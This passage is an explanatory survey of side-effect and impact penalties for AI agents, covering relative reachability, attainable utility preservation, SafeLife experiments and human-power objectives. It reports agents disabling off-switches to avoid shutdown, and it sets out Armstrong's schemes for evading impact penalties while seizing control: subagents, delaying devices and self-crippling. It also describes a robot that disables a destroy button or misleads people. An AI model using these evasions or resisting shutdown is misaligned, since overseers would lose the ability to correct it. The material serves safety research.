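Here $s'$ is the reference agent's state, and $N_i$ is the number of steps to goal $i$. If the real agent needs 3 steps and the reference agent needs 10, the reward is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. If the reference agent can never reach the goal because the customer has eaten the sushi, the reward is zero, so the real agent gains nothing by keeping the sushi from being eaten.

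In a deterministic world, this corrected reward creates exactly the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna said on AXRP that she found it reassuring to reach a familiar measure from a different starting point. The equivalence means that the future-task reward, like relative reachability, ignores gains.

The table gives the average number of side effects per episode in four gridworlds. In the last two, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by trapping boxes against walls.

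| Extra reward | Vase | One box | Two boxes with coins | Three boxes with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when collected, so the agent rewarded for reversibility lost that reward as soon as it collected one. It then had no incentive to be careful with the boxes, while the future-task agent went around them.

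Considering later tasks can also help a robot with its own work. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that moves blocks and finds out its tasks one at a time. During the first task, a planner that considered only the current task put a spare block in the blue region. The second task needed that region, so the robot had to move the block again. A planner that estimated the expected effort of later tasks moved the block out of the way during the first task, with slightly more effort.

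All of these measures count what the agent could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future tasks and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options, not those of the people affected. If a robot locks a vase in a cupboard and keeps the only key, the robot can still do anything with the vase that it could before, but the vase's owner cannot. In a household, the robot's options are a fair substitute for the owner's as long as the robot takes orders. But an AI system that locked in an outcome might keep all of its options while everyone else lost theirs.

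### A goal revealed later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from an agent's uncertainty about its goal and derives a similar reward for keeping options open. It compares the agent to an Uber driver with no passenger yet, who does not know where the next journey will go but can wait somewhere convenient for many likely customers.

In their model, a person knows the true reward function and the agent knows only how probable each candidate is. At some random moment the person reveals the true one, and from then on the agent follows the best policy for it. Before that moment, the agent should balance the average reward it can collect now against its average ability to do well once it learns the goal. If the goal has the same probability $p$ of being revealed at each step, the agent can find its best policy by maximising

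$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V_R^*(s)]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The averages run over the candidate reward functions, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ if $R$ were the true one.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, $V_R^*$ can be as high as 100. With $p = 0.01$, the second term can reach 1, about the same as the first. With $p = 0.1$, it can reach 10, while the first cannot exceed 0.9. So an agent should sacrifice more to stay flexible if it expects to learn its real goal sooner. The 2020 future-task reward is approximately the special case in which each candidate goal is to reach one particular state and all the goals are equally likely.

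The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent can see the whole state of the world, and the person does nothing except reveal the goal. The agent's behaviour does not affect when the goal is revealed, and the agent cannot learn about the goal in any other way. An agent in this model therefore cannot stop the person from correcting it. Turner and colleagues warn that in a world shared with people, an agent that maximised its own power might prevent them from correcting it.

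The formula also rewards the agent for gaining abilities, so it supports keeping options open more than it supports restraint. Turner and colleagues did not derive any existing penalty from their model, and they call choosing the baseline and $f$ "more of an art than a science".

Their experiment tested whether a penalised agent would do well if someone corrected its goal. They trained one agent on the task reward alone and another with attainable utility preservation. They used two gridworlds, the room with the box and one where a person paced back and forth across the agent's path. They then scored both agents as if each had learned a new goal at step 10 and pursued it perfectly from then on.

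The penalised agent scored higher on 78% of 1,000 random reward functions in the box room but on only 49% in the other room, where the median difference was almost zero. Turner and colleagues do not know why the two rooms differed. They also tried a reward function that favoured reaching the goal and penalised the side effect. The penalised agent scored 472 points higher in the box room and 495 higher in the other. When they reversed the function's sign, the agent scored only 2 points lower in the box room and 20 lower in the other.

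The large leads are unsurprising, because the researchers had designed the penalty to pass these tests. The small deficits are more informative, because they mean the penalised agent could still pursue either a goal or its exact opposite, so a designer who had made a serious mistake could still have corrected it. With random goals, the penalty had a clear benefit in one room and little in the other.

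### Too many states

To calculate relative reachability exactly, an agent needs the reachability of every state from every other, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Each vase doubles the number of states because it can be intact or broken. A room with 20 vases has about a million combinations and about a trillion pairs.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states, or having the agent learn separate policies for reaching a variety of distinct states. In large worlds, an agent may never return to exactly the same state, so they also defined a version of reachability that gives partial credit for states similar to the target. The credit is $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two states, so a perfect match counts as 1 and a state at distance 1 counts as about 0.37. Someone has to define the distance, and if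 the definition put a cracked vase close to an intact one, the penalty for cracking it would be small.

The neural network in the table of future-task results was a practical attempt at the problem. It estimated the value of any goal from any state, and it trained on ten goals at a time, drawn from 100 stored states that the agent had visited. It could handle the world with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

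A similar difficulty arises elsewhere in reinforcement learning with the successor representation, a table of how often an agent can expect to visit each situation from each other one. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) notes that the table does not scale to large worlds, and that researchers compress it by describing situations with a short list of features. However, the table describes a single policy, whereas reachability requires the best policy for each target.

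The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids listing states. It builds on attainable utility preservation but allows any scoring function in place of calculated values, and it adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent works.

### Learning what cannot be undone

An agent might also learn which actions are irreversible from the order in which events happen. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a model to put pairs of events from an agent's experience in chronological order. If a chair is sometimes by the window before it is by the door and sometimes the other way round, the model can do little better than guess, which suggests that the agent can move the chair back. A vase is always intact before it is broken, so the model becomes confident of the order, and the agent treats breaking the vase as irreversible. The agent can then lose reward for such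 actions or refuse to take them. This method doesn't require anyone to label data or supply a model of the world.

The method can mistake an agent's habits for irreversible changes. If an agent always walks from the kitchen to the hall and never back, the order is as consistent as it is for the vase. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) make this criticism in *Learning to Undo* and also object that the method looks only a fixed distance ahead and applies one threshold to every action. Like unreachability, order doesn't show which change is worse, since breaking an egg and burning a kitchen both happen in only one order. Some help from people may reduce the errors. *When to Ask for Help* found that an algorithm given some labels for reversible and irreversible states needed significantly fewer human interventions than methods that learned without labels.

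Sorstkins and colleagues replaced the ordering model with a running estimate, $\Phi(s,a)$, of how often the agent gets back to state $s$ within $K$ steps of taking action $a$. The agent loses $\lambda(1-\Phi)$ for each action. The table of estimates has one entry for each state and action, so it is much smaller than a table of all pairs of states, though still too large for a complicated world. They also added a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

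In a standard test where an agent walks along a cliff, the full system reduced falls by more than 99.8%. But when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, most of the benefit turned out to come from the rollback, so the result is weak evidence for the reversibility estimate. A rollback is possible in a simulator or a file system that keeps old versions, but a kitchen robot cannot use one to restore a broken vase.

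## Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which it isn't meant to pursue. These goals can be random. The idea is that an action with a large effect on many arbitrary goals probably also matters for the goal the designers should have specified. Alexander Turner developed the method as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He and his colleagues tested it first in small gridworlds and then in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world.

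### Why arbitrary goals might help

Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a game with several rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place in the first round, little is lost before they correct the reward, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late to prevent the damage. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though it doesn't yet know what that goal is.

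Random goals can be used in place of the correct one if an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase and decrease together. For example, spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs one of the many products it could have made.

The earlier room with three unrepairable vases gives a rough idea of how many goals this takes. Suppose each random goal assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each of the room's eight possible states, and the agent can settle in any state it can still reach. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach. For any one goal, there is a 50% chance that its best state is among those four, which lowers the reward the agent can attain. With five independent goals, there is a 97% chance that this happens for at least one of them.

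The loss also grows sensibly in this example. The agent's best attainable reward per step averages 0.89 with every vase intact, then 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50 as the vases break. Each broken vase adds more to the loss than the one before, whereas under relative reachability each adds half as much as the one before.

None of this guarantees that an agent that becomes less able to achieve the random goals will also become less able to achieve the correct one. Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that when he wrote the first paper, he had no formal explanation of why random goals should protect the correct one, only intuitions, such as that an agent that dies can't achieve anything. His search for an explanation led to the theorems about power that Thorstad disputes.

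### The formula and the learning procedure

Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The no-op is $\varnothing$. For $N$ auxiliary goals, the penalty $P$ and its scale $Z$ are

$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

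and the agent receives

$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{P(s,a)}{Z(s)}$$

where $r$ is the task reward. The comparison with doing nothing at each step makes this a stepwise inaction baseline.

Suppose two auxiliary goals have Q-values of 10 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and 8 and 7 if it acts. The absolute changes are 2 and 3, so the unscaled penalty is 5, because the loss on one goal does not cancel the gain on the other. The scale is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, which is 14. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the scaled penalty is $0.67 \times 5/14 \approx 0.24$, so an action with a task reward of 1 would have a net reward of 0.76.

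Dividing by the scale stops the units from mattering. If the designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by 100, the penalty and the scale would both grow a hundredfold and the cost would stay at 0.24. Adding a constant to the rewards does change the cost, though it shouldn't, because the constant doesn't affect the agent's preferences between actions. With a discount factor of 0.996, an extra 0.01 per step raises every Q-value by 2.5. The penalty is still 5, but the scale becomes 19 and the cost falls to 0.18. A designer can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead.

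The agent usually has to learn the Q-values. In a small world it keeps a table for each auxiliary goal, plus one for the AUP reward, and updates them all after every step. When action $a$ takes it from $s$ to $s'$, it computes a target for each goal:

$$R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

The target for $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the step would have earned under that goal, plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The algorithm moves $Q_i(s,a)$ part of the way towards this target. It updates the AUP table in the same way, calculating the penalty from the current auxiliary tables. The agent can learn about all the goals from a single walk around a room, because it can calculate the reward for each step under every goal. Turner and colleagues proved that the AUP values converge under the standard conditions for this kind of learning, which include trying every action in every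 state again and again.

In a world with a million states and five actions, 30 auxiliary goals require 150 million table entries, far fewer than the trillion that relative reachability requires, one for each pair of states.

### Why gains in ability count

AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more capable, even though designers would be glad if it got better at the right goal, because they also have to stay able to correct it. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it couldn't pursue any goal, so hiding somewhere in the factory would leave it better able to pursue nearly all of them than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding. AUP penalizes hiding heavily because it changes the agent's ability to pursue almost every auxiliary goal. AUP also penalizes the agent for switching itself off when nobody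 was going to, which gives it an incentive to leave the decision to the operators.

The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and influence. An agent that gathered enough of these to lock in an outcome would become better at nearly everything. A penalty only on losses would miss this unless the agent's gains also closed off some of its own options.

Turner and colleagues tested the argument in a gridworld where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The agent shuts down after two steps, too few to reach the goal, unless it disables an off-switch. The right behaviour is therefore to leave the switch alone and fail. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model left the switch alone. When the researchers changed the penalty to count only losses, the agent disabled the switch, which agrees with the result of the DeepMind off-switch test.

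A version of AUP that learned from experience, without a model, also disabled the switch. It compared acting with doing nothing for a single step, which is too short to include the shutdown. With the Q-values of 250 and 249 from the earlier off-switch example, the penalty is 1 and the scale 249, so disabling the switch reduces the reward by only about 0.003. An agent that looks past the deadline compares 250 with 0, and the reduction is about 0.67. Reaching the goal square ends the episode and every auxiliary goal, which takes away another 0.67. That leaves only 0.33 of the reward, less than the agent loses by disabling the switch, so it does better to leave the switch alone. Whether the agent accepted shutdown therefore depended on having a good enough model of what would happen if it did nothing.

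AUP also penalises the agent as much for avoiding a faulty door that is about to trap it as for stopping a supervisor from pressing the switch, because both actions preserve abilities that the agent would otherwise lose. But people would want it to avoid the door. The method in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* keeps AUP's baseline and penalises only negative effects. This avoids penalising the agent for improvements, but by Turner and colleagues' argument it also removes the deterrent against resisting shutdown.

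### Five gridworlds

The off-switch room was one of five tests. In another, the agent could push a box into a corner, and in a third it could bump into a person pacing across its path. The remaining two were the vase and pallet tests from the comparison of baselines. Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals by default, and each goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agents learned over 6,000 episodes, acting entirely at random for the first 4,000. The researchers scored the agents with a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect in each room.

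They also changed one part of the method at a time, to find out which parts mattered.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP, with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
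| AUP, inaction since the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passed the last two tests because they check for bad incentives that only a penalty creates. Every penalised agent avoided the side effects in the box and person rooms, so those results give no reason to prefer a penalty based on random goals to one based on reachable states. The penalised agents' results differed because of the baseline, the treatment of gains and the use of a model. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains.

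More surprisingly, five random goals were enough for the agent in the box room. If an agent's abilities at different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Still, each room had only a few dozen states and a single side effect, which the researchers had put there.

For larger worlds, Turner and colleagues suggested auxiliary goals relevant to the job. A robot might first learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to operate factory equipment. In a later, more ambitious job, AUP would penalize it for any action that affected its ability to do those tasks, without anyone having to list the possible accidents. Lindner and colleagues consider choosing these goals a burden on the designer, who still has to specify which tasks the agent might need to do in future.

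### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells next to it. It earns reward for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns nearby bring no reward and break easily, and one careless step can start a change that spreads. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

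SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the green cells with how they would have been if the agent had never acted. The score is roughly how much the cells would have to be moved to turn one arrangement into the other. Because patterns keep changing, the benchmark averages each arrangement over 1,000 further steps. A perfectly careful agent scores zero in a level without random elements, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4. Wainwright and Eckersley warned researchers not to train agents on this measure, since the green cells represent all the harms a designer fails to think of.

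SafeLife has billions of states, so a goal with a separate random reward for each state would be hopeless to learn. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got a single auxiliary goal from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and then reconstruct it. One network, the encoder, reduced an image of the screen to a single number, and the other tried to rebuild the image from that number. Training had three stages:

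1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on the screens it saw. The encoder's number became the auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, another network learned the Q-values for this reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, whose strength rose gradually.

In effect, the auxiliary goal was to maximize the encoder's number. Nobody had chosen this goal for its connection with green cells.

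The researchers compared AUP with an ordinary agent trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard algorithm. They also tried a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to the ordinary agent | AUP's reward, relative to the ordinary agent | Naive penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
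| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The spawner task was the hardest, and AUP did best there overall. It also finished in two-thirds of the ordinary agent's time. On the removal task, it prevented only a quarter of the side effects.

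An agent that was perfect at the task would earn at least as much reward as a cautious one, so the ordinary agent had not learned the task very well. The 111% therefore does not show that an agent can be cautious without losing reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the auxiliary goal happened to help the AUP agent learn. On the first task, another standard algorithm with no penalty eventually earned more reward than AUP.

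The 28% figure also calls for some caution. In a separate batch of runs on the same task with the same settings, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the ordinary agent and earned 98% as much reward. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, and in the main comparison the researchers tested agents on their training levels. Side effects tended to rise when agents trained on more levels, but AUP caused fewer than the ordinary agent even in its worst setting, including when every episode took place on a new level.

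### Where the naive penalty did better

In the three tasks without spawners, the patterns stay still unless the agent disturbs them. The agent therefore causes every change, and the total number of changed cells closely follows the number of changed green cells. This made the naive penalty very close to the measure the researchers used to score the agents. AUP, by contrast, responds to damage only if it affects the agent's ability to raise the encoder's number.

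The naive penalty's drawback is that it also charges for harmless changes, such as moving a crate that the agent could put back, so the agent does less of its task. AUP charges little for changes that the agent can quickly reverse. If an agent can get from one state to another and back, taking at most $k$ steps each way, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

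$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

SafeLife agents use $\gamma = 0.97$. If moving a crate and putting it back each take five steps, the difference in attainable utility is at most 4.7, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 33.

The naive penalty works badly when there are spawners, because new yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had noticed that an agent with this kind of penalty would rather destroy a spawner than let it produce new cells. This is the same interference seen with the sushi belt, but in a world this large nobody could have arranged it by hand.

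### The puzzle of extra goals

In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects. In SafeLife, agents with one auxiliary goal did well and agents with four or eight did poorly, even though a far larger environment might be expected to need many more goals. Turner and colleagues did not expect this result and could not explain it.

The paper partly explains why side effects usually increased when the encoder kept more numbers for each screen. Goals built from these longer descriptions were harder to learn, and badly estimated Q-values make the penalty noisy. This does not explain why extra goals did harm, because the encoder kept only one number in those runs. As the paper describes the method, every goal built from one number would be that number or a multiple of it, so the extra goals would have added no variety. The reason they did harm is still unclear.

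A variant that replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the screen's pixels cut side effects by 48% on the spawner task but helped much less on the others. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that AUP works to some extent with many uninformative goals. The result also suggests that the choice of goal matters in a large world, and nobody yet knows how to identify a good one in advance.

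### Later tests and doubts

These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers have since tested parts of the idea in other ways. In a 2022 study, Turner and colleagues revealed new goals to the agents partway through and found a clear benefit in the box room but little benefit with the pacing person.

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tried a different approach to SafeLife. They trained a separate "safe agent" only to avoid side effects, then penalised the working agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the safe agent. A safe agent trained on one task could restrain agents on other tasks, and the results on 100 new levels were competitive with a direct penalty on side effects. Miret and colleagues did not run AUP for comparison. Their safe agent also learned from SafeLife's step-by-step signal about side effects,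 which AUP does not use.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tested AUP in a gridworld where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed penalty strength, the agent at one point stood still for 33 of 70 steps in winter, when there was little to harm. It did more harm in summer, but less in winter, than a version whose penalty adjusted during the run. The paper's own method does not need auxiliary Q-values, so it can also apply the penalty to language models.

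Like the future-task reward, AUP protects the agent's own options, not people's. *Be Considerate* (2021) contrasts AUP with methods that consider how an agent's actions affect others. Asked about this on AXRP, Turner said that the agent's abilities are much easier to define than a person's. He added that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. That limit may not hold if the agent can build another agent to act for it.

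Turner had by then become less hopeful that AUP could make a very powerful system safe. Even if the penalty worked, he expected competing firms to keep weakening it to get more out of their systems, until one weakened it too much. He still thought AUP had a practical use in stopping robots from breaking things. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and acknowledges that it does not reliably prevent agents from seeking power.

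## How a capable agent could satisfy the penalty and still gain control

AUP penalizes an agent for changes in its measured abilities, and in a small gridworld the agent can hardly gain influence without changing them. A more capable agent might avoid the penalty by building a machine to act for it, or by giving up abilities it does not need so that its measured ability stays level. Armstrong (2020) worked through such cases on paper in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* and found loopholes in most versions of AUP.

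### Building a second agent

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward the first time any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which stands for any dangerous ability, and the robot is penalized for changes in how well it could pursue that goal. The parts of a second robot, the subagent, lie next to the first robot.

Suppose the baseline is stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step. The robot can then avoid the penalty as follows:

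1. It assembles the subagent without legs and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then whatever it likes.
2. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on.
3. It does nothing from then on.

The first two steps incur no penalty, because the robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, and the idle subagent could not get in its way. After that, the robot always takes the action that the penalty uses for comparison, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

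Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this works against every deviation measure, including the long list of coarse variables. An *Appendix* to the same series adds that a powerful subagent has many ways to keep the first agent's expected rewards steady, which also keeps the penalty low.

Inaction rollouts partly fix the problem, because the simulation then includes some of what the subagent does. But designers have to use the same policy for the rollout as for the baseline. If the robot follows a different policy in the rollout, it can program the subagent to protect the robot's abilities when the robot follows that policy and to act without that restriction otherwise. In reality the robot stands still, so the subagent is free. If the robot also stands still in the rollout, this trick fails because the subagent cannot tell the rollout from reality.

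### Staying weak while the subagent acts

If the baseline is inaction since the start, the robot cannot cancel the penalty by standing still, because the baseline world contains no subagent. AUP has a different weakness here. Suppose the robot starts eight steps from the red button, the discount factor is 0.95, $\lambda$ is 1 and the penalty counts only gains in ability. One route to the blue button takes 10 steps and passes right beside the red button, while another takes 25 steps and stays well away from it.

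Under the auxiliary goal, the red button is worth $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$ to the robot at the start, when it is eight steps away, and 0.95 when it is one step away. If the robot takes the short route, the discounted penalties total 0.84 by the time it reaches the red button, more than the 0.60 it would earn at the blue one. The long route is better and earns it 0.28. But if the robot spends four steps building a subagent that takes the short route, it earns 0.49 and incurs no penalty, because the robot itself is still eight steps from the red button.

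The robot has to give up control of the subagent for this to work. If it could shout "go south!" and the subagent would step onto the red button, the robot's own ability would increase. A penalty on losses instead discourages the robot from giving up control. If the robot gave its only legs to a subagent that ignored orders, it would be penalized for no longer being able to reach the red button, but it could build an obedient subagent without penalty. Armstrong therefore concludes that a penalty on losses alone still works with this baseline.

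AUP normally penalizes both gains and losses, so the robot needs an arrangement that avoids both. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but having a bank card. In the extreme case, the robot is sealed inside a powerful subagent that is committed to obeying it only in circumstances that will never arise.

Even then, the penalty would apply if the subagent headed for the red button, because the robot could then expect the auxiliary reward without moving. The penalty therefore still discourages the robot and the subagent from achieving the auxiliary goal, but it no longer stops the subagent from having the power to achieve it. Limiting that power was the main thing AUP added to earlier measures.

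The table gives Armstrong's verdicts on whether a subagent defeats each penalty.

| Measure | Stepwise inaction | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse variables | Defeated | Holds |
| Relative reachability | Defeated | Holds |
| AUP | Defeated | Mostly defeated |

The two penalties that hold offer little protection against lock-in. Relative reachability does not penalise gains in power, and a penalty based on a list of coarse variables penalises power only once the agent uses it in a way that changes a variable on the list.

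Designers might try to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong imagines the robot sending a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a subagent with a fixed program is bound to its path in much the same way. A commenter suggested dropping the comparison with inaction instead, but noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

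These arguments are about an ideal planner. More auxiliary goals would impose more constraints on the subagent, and the learners in SafeLife were far from capable of finding such a scheme. However, a capable agent would only need to incur a lower penalty by using the subagent than by doing the work itself, and that penalty could still be above zero.

### Long plans and late effects

An agent can also exploit stepwise inaction while it keeps acting. Suppose it can seize control in 100 steps, and that seizing control is the best first move for every auxiliary goal. Pausing for one step would delay control until step 101. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attainable utilities with and without the pause differ by about 1%. Each step of the plan incurs a penalty of about $0.01\lambda$, for a total of about $\lambda$ over the whole takeover. The penalty is this small because the comparison assumes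 that the agent would resume seizing control right after the pause.

A commenter on Turner's first proposal described how an agent could avoid even this penalty. The agent builds a device that watches it for 100 steps and then delays it by one step if it never paused. The agent loses one step whether it pauses now or carries on and is delayed later. It gains control at the same time either way, so the penalty is zero at every step. The agent loses only that step and whatever it uses to build the device.

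Inaction rollouts would defeat this device, because the agent pauses in both simulations and is never delayed. But they would only restore the penalty of about $0.01\lambda$ per step. A baseline of inaction since the start gives a much stronger penalty. Once the agent has control, it is compared with an agent that never acted and is still 100 steps from control, so it incurs a penalty of about $1.7\lambda$ on every step. An agent facing that penalty would have good reason to build a subagent.

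An agent could also evade the penalty by delaying. The subagent's two idle turns were enough to outlast a comparison that covered one step, and a subagent that idled for 1,001 steps would outlast a rollout of 1,000. Discounting makes this unattractive to an impatient agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing, but with 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its value. Patient agents would therefore lose the least by waiting, and they also have the most to gain from lock-in.

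Turner's first version of AUP dealt with delay by dividing time into long epochs, such as 100 years. The agent planned only to the end of the current epoch, and the formula measured its abilities over at least that long. The agent therefore gained nothing by postponing an effect until the next epoch, although a subagent it left behind might not share that limit. The device defeats this version too, because the agent can carry out its 100-step plan within a single epoch.

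### Giving up abilities

The robot can also avoid the penalty without a subagent. In another of Armstrong's examples, it makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then take the short route past the red button without being able to step onto it, so its measured ability never rises. An agent can lower any measure of what it could do by first making itself unable to take actions it would not have taken anyway.

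This defeats a penalty on gains in attainable utility. Penalizing losses as well makes the penalty harder to defeat, because a robot that cannot turn has lost access to the red button. But the agent could restrict itself more exactly by building a machine that detects when it is pursuing an auxiliary goal and holds it to the level it could have reached originally. It could then gather any amount of power for its real goal, and its measured abilities would neither rise nor fall.

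To fix this, Turner proposed making the agent's own task reward the only auxiliary goal. An agent that crippled its ability to pursue its task would then lose what it wanted power for, so the machine would no longer help. Turner also changed the penalty to count only gains and to ignore the reward from the current step.

Armstrong found a way around this version, using the same idea as the delaying device. The agent programs a subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the agent finishes building on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Building and pausing then have the same value at every step. Turner conceded that no other improvement to the formula had fixed this problem.

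Critics also objected that a penalty based only on the task reward cannot protect a vase that the task reward ignores. They expected the agent either to do nothing useful or to simply maximise its reward, depending on the penalty's strength. The only experiment was in the off-switch gridworld, which is far too simple to contain the loopholes. The agent there disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less.

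### Measuring what people can do

These tricks work because the penalty measures the agent's abilities. If it measured what people could still achieve, it would count a lost option whether the agent, a subagent or a boulder had taken it away. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) builds an objective on this idea. Its robot has no task reward and instead tries to increase people's long-term power, which means their ability to reach a wide range of goals. Its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives most of the formulas from axioms.

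A goal here is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The robot does not try to guess which goal anyone actually has. For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, it estimates $V_h(s,g)$, the chance that the person would achieve the goal from state $s$ if they tried. With the recommended settings, the person's power, in bits, is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g V_h(s,g)^2$$

Someone who can achieve whichever of eight goals they choose with certainty has 3 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities of success favours reliable options, so two goals that are certain to be achieved if chosen give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

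Designers also have to decide whose power should count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a single user's empowerment, or control over the future. In 27% to 96% of their randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions, a bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant. The assistant moved boxes to help the user, which in a small space could block someone else.

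Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's power in a way that favours the people who have least:

$$U(s)=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

The robot maximises the discounted sum of $U$ over all future steps. Setting $\eta$ slightly above 1 discourages it from severely disempowering humans for a period now to give them more power later. The robot also chooses its actions with some randomness, because fully maximising an imperfect measure could damage parts of human power that the measure leaves out.

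Suppose two people can each choose among four goals. The sum in brackets is $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$. If the robot leaves one of them with only two goals, that person's term alone is 0.5, so nothing the robot gives the other person can make up for the loss.

The protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have two goals each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's last choice and gives the other two five goals each, the sum falls to $1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$, which counts as an improvement. Under the general rule in the 2026 paper, a person's last choice is safe against gains for up to $2^\xi - 1$ others who have one bit each, where $\xi$ is an inequality parameter that the formula above sets to 1. Protecting one person against a billion would require a $\xi$ of about 30.

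### What the human-power objective predicts and assumes

In small mathematical models, this objective leads to some sensible behaviour. The robot limits the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation before carrying out an order. It also makes binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can achieve more when they know what it will do.

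Heitzig and Potham also predict less welcome behaviour. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. If it did research, some of its findings might be useful only to itself, so its power could grow faster than anyone else's. If it had both a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It would leave the pause button working unless it expected people to use the buttons too often or thought its help too valuable to interrupt.

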